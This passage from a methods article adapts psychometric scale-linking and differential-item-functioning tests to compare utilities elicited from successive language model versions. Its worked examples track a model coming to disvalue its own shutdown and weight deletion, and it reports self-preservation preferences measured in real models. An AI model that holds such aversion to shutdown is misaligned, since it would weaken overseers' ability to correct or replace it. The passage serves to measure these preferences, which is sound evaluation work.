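| Method | A | B | S on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean/mean | 1 | −2 | −7.5 |
| Mean/sigma | 0.5 | −0.25 | −3 |
| Haebara, adapted | 0.55 | −0.43 | −3.5 |
| Stocking–Lord, adapted | 0.58 | −0.54 | −3.7 |
| True value | 0.5 | −0.25 | −3 |

The curve methods overstate the fall in shutdown, even though the four anchors kept their utilities and the example has no sampling error. The correct link puts every anchor in the right place but leaves the new version's curves twice as steep as the old ones, because its noise halved. A larger A makes the new curves less steep but pushes the anchors too far apart. The methods balance these two errors, which makes their A too large.

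The researcher can fix this by dividing by kAσ′ instead of Aσ′ in the new version's curves, where the extra number k accounts for the change in noise. With A = 0.5, B = −0.25 and k = 2, the old and new curves coincide for all four anchors, and S maps to −3. This fix assumes that the noise changed by the same factor for every anchor.

### One fit for both versions

Researchers can also fit both versions at once, which avoids having to link two sets of utilities. Testing bodies call this concurrent calibration. They analyse both groups' answers in a single run that assigns each anchor question one difficulty, so all the results are on one scale.

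For two versions of a language model, the same idea gives this formula:

P(x beats y in version v) = Φ( (μxv − μyv) / (√2 × sv) )

An anchor has the same μ in both versions, and every other outcome has a separate μ in each. The number sv is the version's choice noise. The researcher sets it to 1 for the old version and sets N to 0, which fixes the unit and the zero. A computer then finds the values that make all the recorded choices most probable, by maximising

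Σ [ w ln P + (n − w) ln(1 − P) ]

over all the pairs in both versions, where w is the number of times the model picked x in n replies. In the running example, the fit returns 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the anchors, 0.5 for the new version's noise, and −1 and −3 for shutdown in the old and new versions.

The noise parameter sv is essential. Without it, a single set of anchor utilities would have to fit both the old version's choices and the new version's more consistent ones. The anchors would end up too close together for the new version and too far apart for the old one, and some of the difference would appear as false changes in other outcomes.

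A joint fit uses the data better than two separate fits. In the old version, the life beats "nothing changes" about 98% of the time, which gives some information about the distance between them. In the new version, the two outcomes are six units apart, so twenty replies give almost no information about that distance. Because the two versions share the anchor utilities, the joint fit can estimate the long distances from the old version's noisier choices, and the new version's noise from its choices between close pairs. Mean/sigma would give the new version's utility for the life the same weight as any other, even though it is poorly measured.

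Researchers can also use the joint fit to check whether the anchors stayed the same between versions. With five outcomes, two separate fits have eight free parameters, four for each version, while the joint fit with four anchors has six. In general, k anchors remove k − 2 free parameters. If the joint fit predicts the choices clearly worse than the separate fits, at least one anchor must have changed or some other part of the model must be wrong. Two anchors remove no parameters, so the two-anchor formula gave no way to detect its errors. Even with more anchors, one changed anchor can distort the estimates for all the others, so the researcher still has to find out which one changed.

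### What simulations show about the methods

Nobody knows the true link between two real exams, so researchers mostly compare the methods on simulated answers. Johanson simulated three pairs of groups, with 500 people in each group and 60 questions plus the anchors on each form. The groups in a pair differed in average ability by 1.34, 2.08 or 3.30 standard deviations, which are very large gaps. Johanson linked each pair with 25, 13, 7 and 4 anchors, and compared the error with what remained when using the true link. The table shows how much error each method added with four anchors.

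| Method | Ability gap 1.34 | Ability gap 2.08 | Ability gap 3.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocking–Lord | −1% | +22% | 0% |
| Mean/sigma | +87% | +101% | +85% |
| Concurrent calibration | +53% | +208% | +288% |

Johanson accepted up to 25% added error. Only the curve method met that limit, except with 25 anchors and the smallest ability gap, where every method met it.

One case shows why mean/sigma did badly. With seven anchors and the middle ability gap, the estimated difficulty of one anchor was far off. The true A was 1, but mean/sigma gave 2.42 and the Stocking–Lord method gave 1.35. Stocking–Lord probably resists such errors because a question far beyond anyone's ability barely affects the curves over the range where people's abilities lie. But the study used only one simulated data set for each ability gap, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

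The poor result for concurrent calibration may reflect the software and the small groups. LOGIST often failed to finish the combined analysis within its 40-round limit. *Ability Metric Transformations Involved in Vertical Equating Under Item Response Theory* (Baker, 1984) reported an earlier simulation with 1,000 people in each group and the same bell-curve model as a Thurstonian fit. Analysing everyone together gave the smallest errors of three approaches, although it did worse when one group's abilities varied more than the other's. For language models, the parameter sv is meant to prevent the corresponding problem.

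Researchers should also fit the anchor outcomes together with the rest of the list, rather than in a separate small study, because Baker's estimates were more accurate that way. When Baker analysed the 14 anchor questions as a separate short test, the estimate of the second group's average ability was off by 0.18. When Baker analysed them together with each group's 43 other questions, the error was 0.06.

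Weber and colleagues ran a much larger simulation, with 400 combinations of test length, number of anchors, sample size and guessing, and 1,000 simulated data sets for each. Every run linked three forms in a row. The average root mean square error in ability was 23.1 for mean/sigma, 7.1 for mean/mean, 3.1 for Stocking–Lord and 1.2 for Haebara, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. They conclude that the choice of method has rather minor effects. This holds for the correlation between estimated and true abilities, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, but errors in the zero or unit hardly change a correlation.

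These large averages come from a few links that failed completely, mostly in very small samples. The average error across all methods was 40 with 25 people per form and 0.6 with 500. It was 25 when anchors made up 5% of the questions (one to four anchors) and 2.5 when they made up 20%. Anchors with high discrimination also gave better estimates of ability. For language models, that is a reason to prefer anchor outcomes on which a version's choices vary little between replies, as long as the pairs are close enough to measure.

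*The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) provides the best evidence from real answers. Benton and Carroll split each of 1,000 exams set by Cambridge's exam boards, all with at least 5,000 candidates, into two forms with some questions in common. They used all the candidates' scores to establish how marks on the two forms corresponded. They then tested how well 69 techniques could recover that correspondence from samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates per form, in 60 scenarios.

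Many techniques did about equally well. Among the IRT methods, concurrent calibration usually came first and Stocking–Lord beat Haebara, both by tiny margins. In a typical scenario with 500 candidates per form and moderately different groups, the average error was 1.18% of the available marks for concurrent calibration and 1.24% for Stocking–Lord. Benton and Carroll's concurrent method allowed the groups to have different distributions of ability. They did not test mean/sigma with IRT. With 100 candidates or fewer, the Rasch model beat the more complex IRT models, which suggests that researchers with few replies should give all outcomes the same spread.

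This evidence doesn't show which method is best for language models. Johanson, Baker, and Weber and colleagues gave each anchor question the same discrimination in both groups, which favours the methods that use discrimination. Benton and Carroll split the candidates of a single exam, so there was little reason for a question's discrimination to differ much between groups. If noise halves from one version to the next, discrimination is no longer the same, and the curve methods give the wrong answer, as the running example shows. The best choice is probably a joint fit with a noise parameter for each version, checked against mean/sigma. If the two disagree, a badly measured anchor is the most likely cause.

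### When the outcome list changes

Researchers revise their lists of outcomes, and a developer may withdraw an old model version before anyone can test it on the new list. The old and new lists may then share few or no anchors.

Testing bodies sometimes link exams through shared test-takers instead of shared questions. Yu and Osborn Popp (2005), in *Test Equating by Common Items and Common Subjects*, describe two computer-skills exams with no questions in common, both taken by the same 30 people. They analysed each exam separately, shifted one set of ability estimates so that the averages agreed, and checked whether each person's two scores matched within the margin of error. The scores matched for all but three people. Once the ability estimates agree, the same shift puts the questions from both exams on one scale.

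In a second example, the same people took three practice exams and the real one. Their abilities were steady across the practice exams but not on the real exam. Yu and Osborn Popp concluded that the real exam probably measured something different.

A language model with fixed weights can serve as the common person. People learn from the first exam and tire during the second, but a model's weights stay the same if the researcher doesn't change the settings. However, a person's ability connects two exams because it lies on the same scale as the difficulty of the questions, and a model has no such position on its own utility scale. The bridging model therefore has to choose between outcomes from the old list and outcomes from the new one.

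Suppose the new list drops N, M, K and L, keeps S, and adds two anchors, a repaired clinic (C) and clean water for a village (W). The old version is no longer available, so a bridging model compares all the outcomes. Its fit gives 1, 2.5, 4 and 5.5 for the four old anchors, 3.25 for C and 4.75 for W. The link from the bridging model to the old version has A = 0.67 and B = −0.67, so C and W are worth 1.5 and 2.5 on the old scale. In the new version's fit, C is at 3.5, W at 5.5 and S at −5.5. Linking C and W to their old-scale values again gives A = 0.5 and B = −0.25, which puts S at −3.

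This works only if the old version would have placed C and W where the bridging model did, relative to the other four outcomes. Nobody can check that directly once the old version is gone, but the researcher can use several bridging models from different developers and see whether they place the new anchors in similar positions. If their placements of C differ widely, C is a poor anchor.

### Chains of versions

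A developer that releases a model every few months soon has many versions to compare. Linking each one to the version before gives a chain. If u₁ = A₁₂u₂ + B₁₂ converts the second version to the first version's scale, and u₂ = A₂₃u₃ + B₂₃ converts the third to the second's, then

u₁ = A₁₂A₂₃u₃ + (A₁₂B₂₃ + B₁₂)

The units multiply, so their errors do too. If the estimated unit at each link is off by about 5% at random, the error after nine links is about 15%, because the errors partly cancel. If the estimate is 5% too high at every link, the error is 55%.

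The errors in successive links could plausibly run in the same direction. Newer versions tend to be more decisive, so regularisation shortens their long gaps more. The anchors in each new version would then look closer together than they are, and each link would stretch that version's utilities slightly too much. Over many releases, the chain could show values steadily strengthening when they had not.

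With mean/sigma and the same anchors throughout, the errors don't build up. A₁₂ is sd₁/sd₂ and A₂₃ is sd₂/sd₃, so sd₂ cancels and their product is sd₁/sd₃. The chain gives the same result as linking the third version directly to the first. Errors can build up when researchers replace anchors along the way or use a curve method.

Linking each version directly to one reference version avoids the long chain, but each anchor must then keep the same utility over the whole period, not just between neighbouring releases. Testing researchers compare the two routes and call the difference scale drift. For language models, this comparison is informative only if the routes use at least partly different anchors, because mean/sigma linking with the same anchors always gives the same result by both routes. A joint fit of all the versions can combine the two approaches by giving an anchor one shared utility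 across the releases where the researcher trusts it and separate utilities in the others.

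## When the anchors themselves have changed

Every linking method assumes that the anchors kept their utility between versions. Checking this assumption is circular, because comparing an anchor's old and new utilities requires a common scale, and building that scale requires stable anchors. The psychometrician William Angoff described the same problem for exam questions in 1982.

In the running example, suppose a researcher doesn't suspect that shutdown (S) has changed and links the two versions by matching means and standard deviations on all five outcomes. The estimated unit A is then 0.34 instead of 0.5. S seems to fall by 0.47 instead of 2, and "nothing changes" (N), which never moved, seems to rise by 0.59. Using S as an anchor hides most of its change and spreads the rest over the other outcomes.

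### Testing one outcome at a time

Testing bodies look for bad anchors with tests for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF if people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. For example, a maths problem about baseball might be harder for pupils who have never seen a game than for equally able pupils who have. For language models, the counterpart is an outcome whose utility still differs between versions after their scales are linked.

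One of the oldest DIF tests, by Frederic Lord, carries over directly. The researcher links the versions, takes the remaining difference in an outcome's utility, and divides it by its standard error:

z = (Aμ_new + B − μ_old) / √(se_old² + A² × se_new²)

If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The formula treats A and B as known, so a bad link distorts every z. Other DIF tests rely on similar assumptions. For example, *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, notes that the Mantel–Haenszel procedure assumes every question except the one being tested is free of DIF.

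The usual remedy is purification. The researcher starts with every outcome as an anchor, tests each one, drops those that fail, links again with the rest, and repeats until no anchor fails. Suppose every fitted utility in the running example has a standard error of 0.1. In the first round, N has the z furthest from zero (5.6), followed by S (−4.5), the saved life L (−3.3) and the schoolbooks M (2.6). Dropping all four would leave only the saved house K, and a single anchor can't determine the unit. The table shows the result of dropping only the worst anchor each round.

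| Outcome | True change | Apparent change, all five as anchors | After dropping N | After dropping N and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: nothing changes | 0 | +0.59 | +0.76 | +0.90 |
| M: a school gets books | 0 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.55 |
| K: a house is saved from fire | 0 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +0.20 |
| L: a life is saved | 0 | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| S: the model is shut down | −2 | −0.47 | −0.19 | −0.04 |

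The procedure stops after the third link, because none of the remaining anchors (K, L and S) has a z beyond 1.96. Purification has removed two stable outcomes and kept S, the one that changed, which now looks the most stable. S is so far from the other outcomes in the new version that it pulls the line towards itself, making the outcomes at the other end seem to have changed.

A list of five outcomes is a hard test for purification because S alone is a fifth of it. Purification works better when only a few outcomes on a long list have changed, or when changes in opposite directions cancel. But Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, notes that the common two-stage version produces too many false alarms once about a quarter of the questions have shifted in the same direction.

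When anchors have changed, more data can increase false alarms. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, simulated exams of 40 questions, 40% of which had become easier for one group. One common method first tests each question against all the others, then keeps the four that seem most stable as anchors. Its false alarm rate should have been 5%, but it rose to as much as 25% as the number of test-takers grew. Larger samples shrink the standard errors without removing the bias in the link, so smaller and smaller false differences become statistically significant.

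### Starting from outcomes that agree

Instead of purifying a contaminated anchor set, one can start with a few anchors and add more. Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2013) introduced the iterative forward method, which does this, and compared it in simulations with using all the other questions, using a fixed number of anchors, and removing anchors step by step. Strobl and colleagues describe it as one of the two best performers in an earlier comparison. In their own simulations, it detected more of the changed questions than the other methods did, but when 40% of the questions had changed in one direction, its false alarm rate also rose above 5% in small and medium samples.

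The running example shows why starting with only a few outcomes can help. Any two outcomes determine a link, so the researcher can try each of the ten pairs and count how many other outcomes its link lines up. A link from any two of N, M, K and L lines up the other two exactly but not S, while a link from a pair that includes S lines up no other outcomes.

A simpler calculation uses the same fact. For each pair, the researcher divides the gap between the two outcomes in the old version by their gap in the new one to estimate the unit A. The four pairs that include S give 0.17, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.33, and the other six all give 0.5, so the median is 0.5. The researcher then estimates B from each outcome by subtracting half its new utility from its old one. The estimate is −0.25 for N, M, K and L and 1.75 for S, so the median is −0.25. With A = 0.5 and B = −0.25, the new utility of S converts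 to its true value of −3 on the old scale.

Halpin turns the second step into a formal method called robust scaling. Each question supplies its own estimate of the shift between the scales, and the method treats questions with DIF as outliers among these estimates. It starts from a robust guess, such as the median, and gives each question a weight that depends on its distance d from the current guess:

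weight = (1 − (d/k)²)² if d is between −k and k, and 0 otherwise

The cut-off k is 1.96 standard errors for a 5% test. The weighted average becomes the new guess, and the calculation repeats until the average stops changing. In the running example, with standard errors of 0.1 again, k is about 0.22. S lies 2 units from the median and gets a weight of 0, while an outcome 0.11 away would get 0.56. The method flags questions with zero weight as changed, so it does the linking and the DIF test together.

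Halpin tested the method on simulated exams with 16 questions and 500 people per group, shifting some questions by the same amount in the same direction. The method's false alarm rate stayed acceptable until 7 of the 16 had shifted, while three other methods did worse as more questions shifted. But when only one question had changed, the method was less likely to detect the change than a standard likelihood-ratio test, which compares a model that lets the question differ between the groups with one that doesn't.

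Halpin estimates the difference in unit from the questions' discriminations. For outcomes, this would mix up the difference in unit with choice noise, as the mean/mean method did. The median of the pairwise ratios avoids this, but it is less robust than a median of single outcomes because a changed outcome affects every pair it belongs to. If 30% of a long list changes in unrelated ways, only 49% of the pairs contain no changed outcome.

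Halpin (2024), in *Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, adds a useful check, which is to report the difference between the plain average of the estimates and the robust one. In the example, with the unit already set to 0.5, the plain average of the five estimates of B is 0.15 and the robust estimate is −0.25. Using the plain average would therefore make every unchanged outcome seem to rise by 0.4 old units. If the two estimates nearly agree, changed anchors probably have little effect on the zero, although two badly contaminated averages can also coincide.

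### When half the outcomes move together

All these methods depend on an assumption about how many outcomes moved. Halpin proves that, with enough data, the robust estimate converges to the shift shared by the most questions. Two unchanged questions would therefore be enough in principle if every changed question moved by a different amount, but the unchanged questions must outnumber the changed ones if those all moved by the same amount.

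Suppose a list has four outcomes: N, M, S and a new one, "the model's weights are deleted" (D). Their old utilities are 0, 1, −1 and −2, and in the new version's fit they are 0.5, 2.5, −5.5 and −7.5. The gap between N and M and the gap between S and D both give a unit of 0.5. But N and M give a B of −0.25, while S and D give 1.75. With the first B, the model came to dislike shutdown and deletion by 2 units more. With the second, it came to like the status quo and schoolbooks by 2 units more. Both explanations predict every choice equally well, and two outcomes support each B, so there is no majority to decide between them.

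Halpin makes the same argument for exams, where shifting the scale swaps which questions show DIF and which don't. The swap is always possible, but when fewer than half the questions have moved, a researcher can prefer the explanation that involves fewer changes. When exactly half have moved together, both explanations involve the same number of changes. Halpin therefore argues informally that no useful method could tolerate more than half the questions moving.

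The direction in which anchors shift matters, as well as how many shift. Halpin compared ten questions about children's learning from UNICEF surveys in Fiji and Vietnam and found DIF in the intercepts (how easy a question is) of six. The robust method still had one clearly best solution, because the six questions hadn't all shifted in the same direction.

Strobl and colleagues interpret the tie differently. They simulated tests in which 60% of the questions had shifted by the same amount, and most methods took the larger group of questions to be the stable one. That was a mistake by the simulation's labels, but they argue that treating either group as stable is equally valid. Their method shifts the question difficulties estimated for one group of test takers relative to those estimated for the other. At each position, it computes the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality.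 Here the index measures how unequally the remaining differences are spread among the questions, and it is high when a few questions account for nearly all of the difference.

In the running example, once the unit is correct, the Gini index is 0.8 where N, M, K and L line up and 0.2 where S does. In the four-outcome example, it is 0.5 at both positions. Strobl and colleagues recommend showing the whole curve and examining each peak. One weakness is that a peak always falls where one question lines up exactly, so that question's measurement error carries over into the link.

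A shared shift is a realistic worry for language models because developers don't train on outcomes one at a time. A change in how a model talks about itself could move dozens of AI-related outcomes by similar amounts. Suppose that, on a list of 500 outcomes, 200 AI-related ones move together, 150 others stay put, and the remaining 150 move by differing amounts. The robust method would pick the 200 as the stable group and report that the 150 unchanged outcomes had all shifted. Smaller shared shifts can also bias the link, because a group that moves by less than the cut-off keeps some of its weight.

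A proportional strengthening of every value would also escape any comparison of anchors, because the link would put it down to choice noise.

Breaking a tie requires information beyond the fitted utilities. Choices between bundles can locate each version's zero without anchors, if a bundle's utility is the sum of the utilities of its parts. A developer's account of what the training targeted would also help. Without such information, a report can say only that two groups of outcomes moved apart, and must leave the direction open.

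### Anchors across languages

The closest tests on language models are 2026 studies that compare languages instead of versions. They cover safety prompts and ability tests, not utilities, but they have the same circularity problem.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings. They fitted an item response model in which a configuration's "ability" is its tendency to respond safely and a prompt's difficulty is how hard it is to respond to safely. They wanted to find prompts that were unusually hard or easy in a given language, after allowing for that language's overall effect.

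Iterative purification, the first method tried, left no anchors. A prompt could be stable in one language but shift in another, and few could be stable in all ten. Finding one set of anchors for ten successive releases of a model is likely to be difficult for the same reason.

The team excluded prompts with safety rates below 5% or above 95%, computed Lord's statistic between English and each other language, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest average statistic as anchors. The fit pulled the anchors' differences between languages strongly towards zero but didn't force them to be identical, so an imperfect anchor could still differ slightly.

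To test the selection, they simulated data of the same size in which they knew which prompts had changed. The table shows the recovery rate, which is the share of the 40 chosen anchors that were unchanged, averaged over 300 simulations per cell.

| Prompts that changed | Choosing at random | Changes split evenly between harder and easier | All changes in one direction | Realistic mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
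| 10% | about 90% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | about 75% | 99.1% | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| 40% | about 60% | 97.6% | 66.2% | 82.7% |
| 50% | about 50% | 95.8% | 39.6% | 73.0% |

The number of changed prompts mattered much less than whether they changed in the same direction. When half the prompts changed, nearly all the anchors were sound if the changes went in both directions, but the method did worse than random selection if they all went in one direction. The result for the realistic mix, in which 59% of the changes made prompts harder, was in between. The changes in that mix came from the team's own estimates, which depend on the anchors they had chosen, so Zhang and colleagues call it a self-consistency check and not independent validation.

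They also checked the anchors with a method that doesn't need a common scale, because it compares configurations with equal total scores. By that measure the anchors differed much less between languages than the other candidates did (a median statistic of 20.0 against 51.8), though they were not perfectly stable. Replacing English with another reference language changed many of the details. The lists of the 100 largest differences had an average overlap of 0.38, or about 55 shared entries between two lists. A researcher tracking several versions should therefore check whether the largest apparent changes remain with a different reference version.

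Some of the largest differences turned out to be translation mistakes, which statistics alone couldn't have shown. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Outcomes keep their wording between model versions, but a newer version may interpret an ambiguous description differently. A person should therefore read every outcome that a DIF test flags before calling the difference a change in values.

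Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on translations of two ability tests, MGSM (250 maths word problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions in seven). They used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. After linking, an average of 48.3% of the remaining MGSM questions and 31.8% of the remaining Global MMLU questions differed significantly from their English versions. The rate reached 63% for Swahili and Telugu on MGSM and 69% for Swahili on Global MMLU. They limited the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%. This precaution is also sensible when comparing 500 outcomes, because testing each at the 5% level would flag about 25 even if nothing had changed.

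These rates are high enough to make the majority assumption doubtful for translated tests. It is unknown whether a new model release disturbs as large a share of outcomes as translation does of exam questions. The share could easily be smaller, because the wording stays the same, but researchers shouldn't assume that most outcomes are stable.

Ranks don't depend on the zero or the unit, but choosing anchors by rank is not entirely safe, because an outcome with no close neighbours can move a long way without changing rank. In the running example all five outcomes kept their rank, so this rule would accept S as well as N.

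Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty for DIF because discrimination varied so much between languages that they couldn't identify any stable anchors for it. This is another reason to take the unit from distances between outcomes rather than from their spreads.

### Which kinds of outcome hold still

The best available evidence on utilities themselves comes from Trhlik and colleagues, who compared each model with itself across writing settings rather than across versions. An outcome that moves on the scale when the same model writes a Reddit post instead of a news article is unlikely to stay in place through months of further training. The table gives averages over the five models and all pairs of settings. The first figure is for the order of outcomes within one subject, and the other two use each outcome's place in the whole list of 50.

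| Subject | Rank correlation within the subject | Average move, in places | Comparisons with a significant move |
|---|---|---|---|
| World events | 0.96 | 1.4 | 7% |
| Money | 0.94 | 2.1 | 20% |
| Powers gained by AI | 0.96 | 2.7 | 19% |
| The model's own preservation | 0.94 | 2.7 | 22% |
| Human life | 0.88 | 2.9 | 24% |
| Animals | 0.92 | 3.1 | 34% |

The positions of world events, such as nuclear war or a cure for Alzheimer's disease, changed least between versions. Outcomes involving human life and self-preservation moved more, and these are the subjects that people most want to compare. A saved life, which many of the examples here use as an anchor, would therefore be a questionable choice in practice.

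Averages over models can mislead. Money looks fairly stable on average, but the share of comparisons that moved significantly was only 4% for Llama-3.3-70B and 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's share was high partly because the Reddit setting made debts weigh more heavily. Researchers should therefore check whether an anchor is stable in the models they are studying.

The spacing between outcomes' utilities may also explain part of the pattern. The human-life outcomes describe nearly the same event in seven regions of the world, so small shifts in utility can reorder them. The utility of nuclear war can change a lot and still rank at the bottom. World events may have kept their ranks because their utilities held steady or because few other outcomes had similar utilities, and we can't determine which from rank correlations.

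Spacing also creates the main trade-off in choosing anchors. Extreme outcomes are the most likely to keep their place, but a model always or never picks them. Their fitted utility therefore depends largely on the regularisation, which often affects both versions similarly.

Suppose that nuclear war loses every comparison in both versions, and that the regularisation places it at −10 in both fits. A researcher who adds it to the four sound anchors and links by means and standard deviations gets a unit of 0.82 instead of 0.5. S then seems to fall by almost 5 units instead of 2, and the saved life seems to gain 0.86. This error can arise even if the utility of nuclear war hasn't changed, because its fitted distance should have doubled when the noise halved, but the regularisation kept it at −10. An anchor like this biases the estimated unit towards 1, the value it would have if the noise hadn't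 changed.

### Choosing anchors

*Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items* describes selecting anchors either from prior knowledge or expert advice, or from a preliminary analysis of the data. For language models both methods are necessary, because experts can't foresee every side effect of training, and when two groups of outcomes are equally plausible as anchors, the data can't determine which to use. The following criteria combine the two methods.

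1. Researchers should choose the candidates before seeing the new version's utilities, and write down for each one why training is unlikely to have changed it.
2. Candidates shouldn't come from the subject under study. In a study of shutdown, no outcome about AI systems should be an anchor.
3. They should come from many unrelated subjects. If ten subjects supply ten anchors each, a shift in one subject contaminates a tenth of the anchors, which robust methods can handle.
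4. Their descriptions shouldn't depend on the date, because a newer version has usually read more recent news.
5. Each anchor should sometimes win and sometimes lose against its neighbours in both versions. The 5% and 95% limits that Zhang and colleagues used would put neighbouring anchors at most 2.3 units apart on each version's own Thurstonian scale. Extreme outcomes can stay on the list as a check on the ranking, but they shouldn't help to set the unit.
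6. An anchor should hold its position within a single version when the wording or the setting changes.

We can then use the data to reject candidate anchors. Passing a test for differential item functioning (DIF) is only weak evidence that an anchor is stable when the standard error is large. Lee, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning*, first look for questions that may have DIF, using criteria that include the Bayesian information criterion. They then identify DIF-free anchors with the Akaike information criterion, which usually requires less evidence to conclude that there is a difference. An outcome that shows no change even by this standard is a safer anchor.

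If the surviving anchors still split into groups that imply different zeros, the researcher should publish the link estimated from each sizeable group and list the outcomes in that group. Readers can then judge which group's utilities were more likely to have stayed the same.

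## Comparisons that do not need a common scale

If the anchors split into two equally plausible groups, a researcher can't tell which outcomes kept their utility. But some comparisons between versions give the same result regardless of each scale's zero and unit, so they need no anchors. Each leaves out something a linked comparison would show.

### Order and relative distance

Shifting or stretching a scale can't reorder the outcomes on it, so any two versions' rankings can be compared directly. A researcher can check a single reversal without fitting utilities. Suppose the old version picks the house over the books in at least 15 of 20 replies, and the new version does so in at most 5. A version indifferent between the two would give a split at least that lopsided only about 4% of the time, so the preference has very probably reversed. A change in choice noise can't explain the result,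 because it can move the share of replies picking the house towards or away from 50% but not across it.

Rankings are a crude measure of change, though, because they depend heavily on how close together the outcomes lie. In the running example, shutdown (S) fell by 2 units but kept its rank. Spearman's rank correlation, which Trhlik and colleagues used to compare writing settings, is therefore 1 between the two versions.

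Ratios of gaps carry more information and, unlike ratios of the utilities themselves, don't depend on the zero. In the running example, the gap between S and "nothing changes" (N) was a third as long as the gap between N and the saved life (L) in the old version, and the two gaps are equal in the new one. If the gap between S and N is the yardstick instead, every other gap between neighbouring outcomes shrank to a third. Both statements correctly describe the same change. The two-anchor formula uses the same arithmetic, but a researcher who uses it also claims that the yardstick stayed the same.

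A list of K outcomes has K − 1 gaps between neighbours. Dividing every gap by one of them leaves K − 2 independent ratios, which is three for the five outcomes in the example. Apart from the noise and the conventions, these ratios are all that a fit with equal spreads can establish about distances.

### Testing all the utilities at once

In 1993, Swait and Louviere explained how differences in noise can look like differences in taste. They also proposed a test of whether two groups have the same tastes after accounting for differences in noise. The test can be applied to two versions of a language model in three steps.

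1. Fit each version's choices separately and record how probable each fit makes the recorded replies, as the log-likelihoods L_old and L_new.
2. Fit both versions together with one shared set of utilities, letting only the noise differ, and record L_pooled.
3. Compute LR = −2 [L_pooled − (L_old + L_new)].

The pooled fit is the joint fit described earlier with all K outcomes as anchors. It can't fit the replies better than the separate fits do, so LR is zero or more, and a large LR means that no single set of utilities describes both versions well. The pooled fit has K − 2 fewer free parameters than the separate fits, one for each independent ratio. If the two versions differ only in noise, LR follows a chi-square distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, at least when there are many replies. The 5% threshold is 7.8 for five outcomes and about 551 for 500 outcomes.

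If LR stays below the threshold, the researcher then tests whether the noise changed, by fitting the pooled model again with equal noise for both versions and doubling the drop in log-likelihood. This second test has one degree of freedom and a threshold of 3.8. Swait and Louviere ran it only when the first test had found no difference in tastes, because the ratio of the noise has no clear meaning when two groups have different tastes. Davis, Burton and Kragt note in a working paper on choice models that the amount of noise can depend on characteristics of the person or of the choice task. For a language model, the researcher could let the noise depend on the length of the two descriptions.

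A low LR is weak evidence that nothing changed unless the data were sufficient to detect a change. Suppose that in the running example shutdown had kept its utility and only the noise had halved. The new version would then pick shutdown over "nothing changes" in 8% of replies, and would avoid it in all 20 replies about one time in five. The actual new version practically always avoids it, so a fall of two units can easily go undetected with 20 replies. The other pairs with shutdown help even less, because the new version would hardly ever pick it in either case. With 60 replies, a version for which shutdown had kept its utility would avoid it every time in less than 1% of cases.

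Large studies have the opposite problem. With 500 outcomes and hundreds of thousands of replies, even trivial differences will push LR over the threshold, so the test will reject equality for almost any two releases. The size of the disagreement is then more useful than the test result. To measure it, the researcher can leave some pairs out of the fits and report how much worse the pooled utilities predict those pairs than each version's own utilities do.

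The test can also reject equality when no utility has changed. It assumes that one number describes each version's noise, so a change in the share of random replies would raise LR. Regularisation also makes LR depart from the chi-square distribution. Simulating both versions' replies many times from the pooled fit, and analysing each simulated data set like the real one, gives a safer threshold.

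### Testing pairs of outcomes

Rejecting equality doesn't show which outcomes changed. The tests for differential item functioning (DIF) described earlier check each outcome separately, so they need to link the scales first. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, argue against testing questions individually, because exam answers determine how much harder one question is than another, but not how hard either is on its own. They therefore define DIF for pairs of questions. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, had already described DIF as questions changing relative to each other. The 2015 test resembles Lord's, but a significant result means that the difference in difficulty between two questions changed, without showing which question changed.

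For outcomes x and y, let g be the fitted gap between them in each version. An adaptation of the test is

z = (A × g_new − g_old) / √(se_old² + A² × se_new²)

where each standard error belongs to the gap as a whole. Lord's formula needed the shift B between the two zeros, and here B has cancelled. The unit A remains. Bechger and Maris developed their test for the Rasch model, which gives every question the same discrimination, so gaps from two groups of test-takers already share a unit. Gaps from two model versions don't, because the noise may have changed.

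The pairwise view is most useful for the tie between two groups of anchors. In the earlier four-outcome example, "nothing changes" (N) and the schoolbooks (M) implied one zero point, while shutdown (S) and the deletion of the model's weights (D) implied another. The table uses the example's assumption that the noise halved, so A is 0.5.

| Pair | Old gap | New gap | New gap × 0.5 | Change in old units |
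|---|---|---|---|---|
| N and M | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| S and D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| N and S | 1 | 6 | 3 | +2 |
| N and D | 2 | 8 | 4 | +2 |
| M and S | 2 | 8 | 4 | +2 |
| M and D | 3 | 10 | 5 | +2 |

The gaps within each group stayed the same, and all four gaps between the groups grew by 2. This describes the change completely without requiring us to decide which group moved. Without the assumption about noise, the finding is weaker, and we can say only that the gap between N and S grew sixfold while the gap between N and M doubled.

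With 500 outcomes, testing every pair at the 5% level would flag about 6,200 pairs even if nothing had changed. The researcher should choose the important pairs in advance, or look for blocks of outcomes that moved together, such as the two in the table.

### Exchange rates between goods

An exchange rate is a more concrete measure that survives a change of scale. It answers questions such as how many lives saved in one country a model treats as equal to one life saved in another. To estimate it, Mazeika and colleagues described outcomes as N units of a good X, computed a utility for each quantity, and fitted a curve through the utilities for each good:

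U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here b is the utility of a single unit, since ln(1) is 0, and a measures how steeply utility rises with quantity. Two amounts of goods i and j are equally good when their utilities match, so that

ln N_i = (a_j ln N_j + b_j − b_i) / a_i

If both goods have the same a, this simplifies to a fixed rate:

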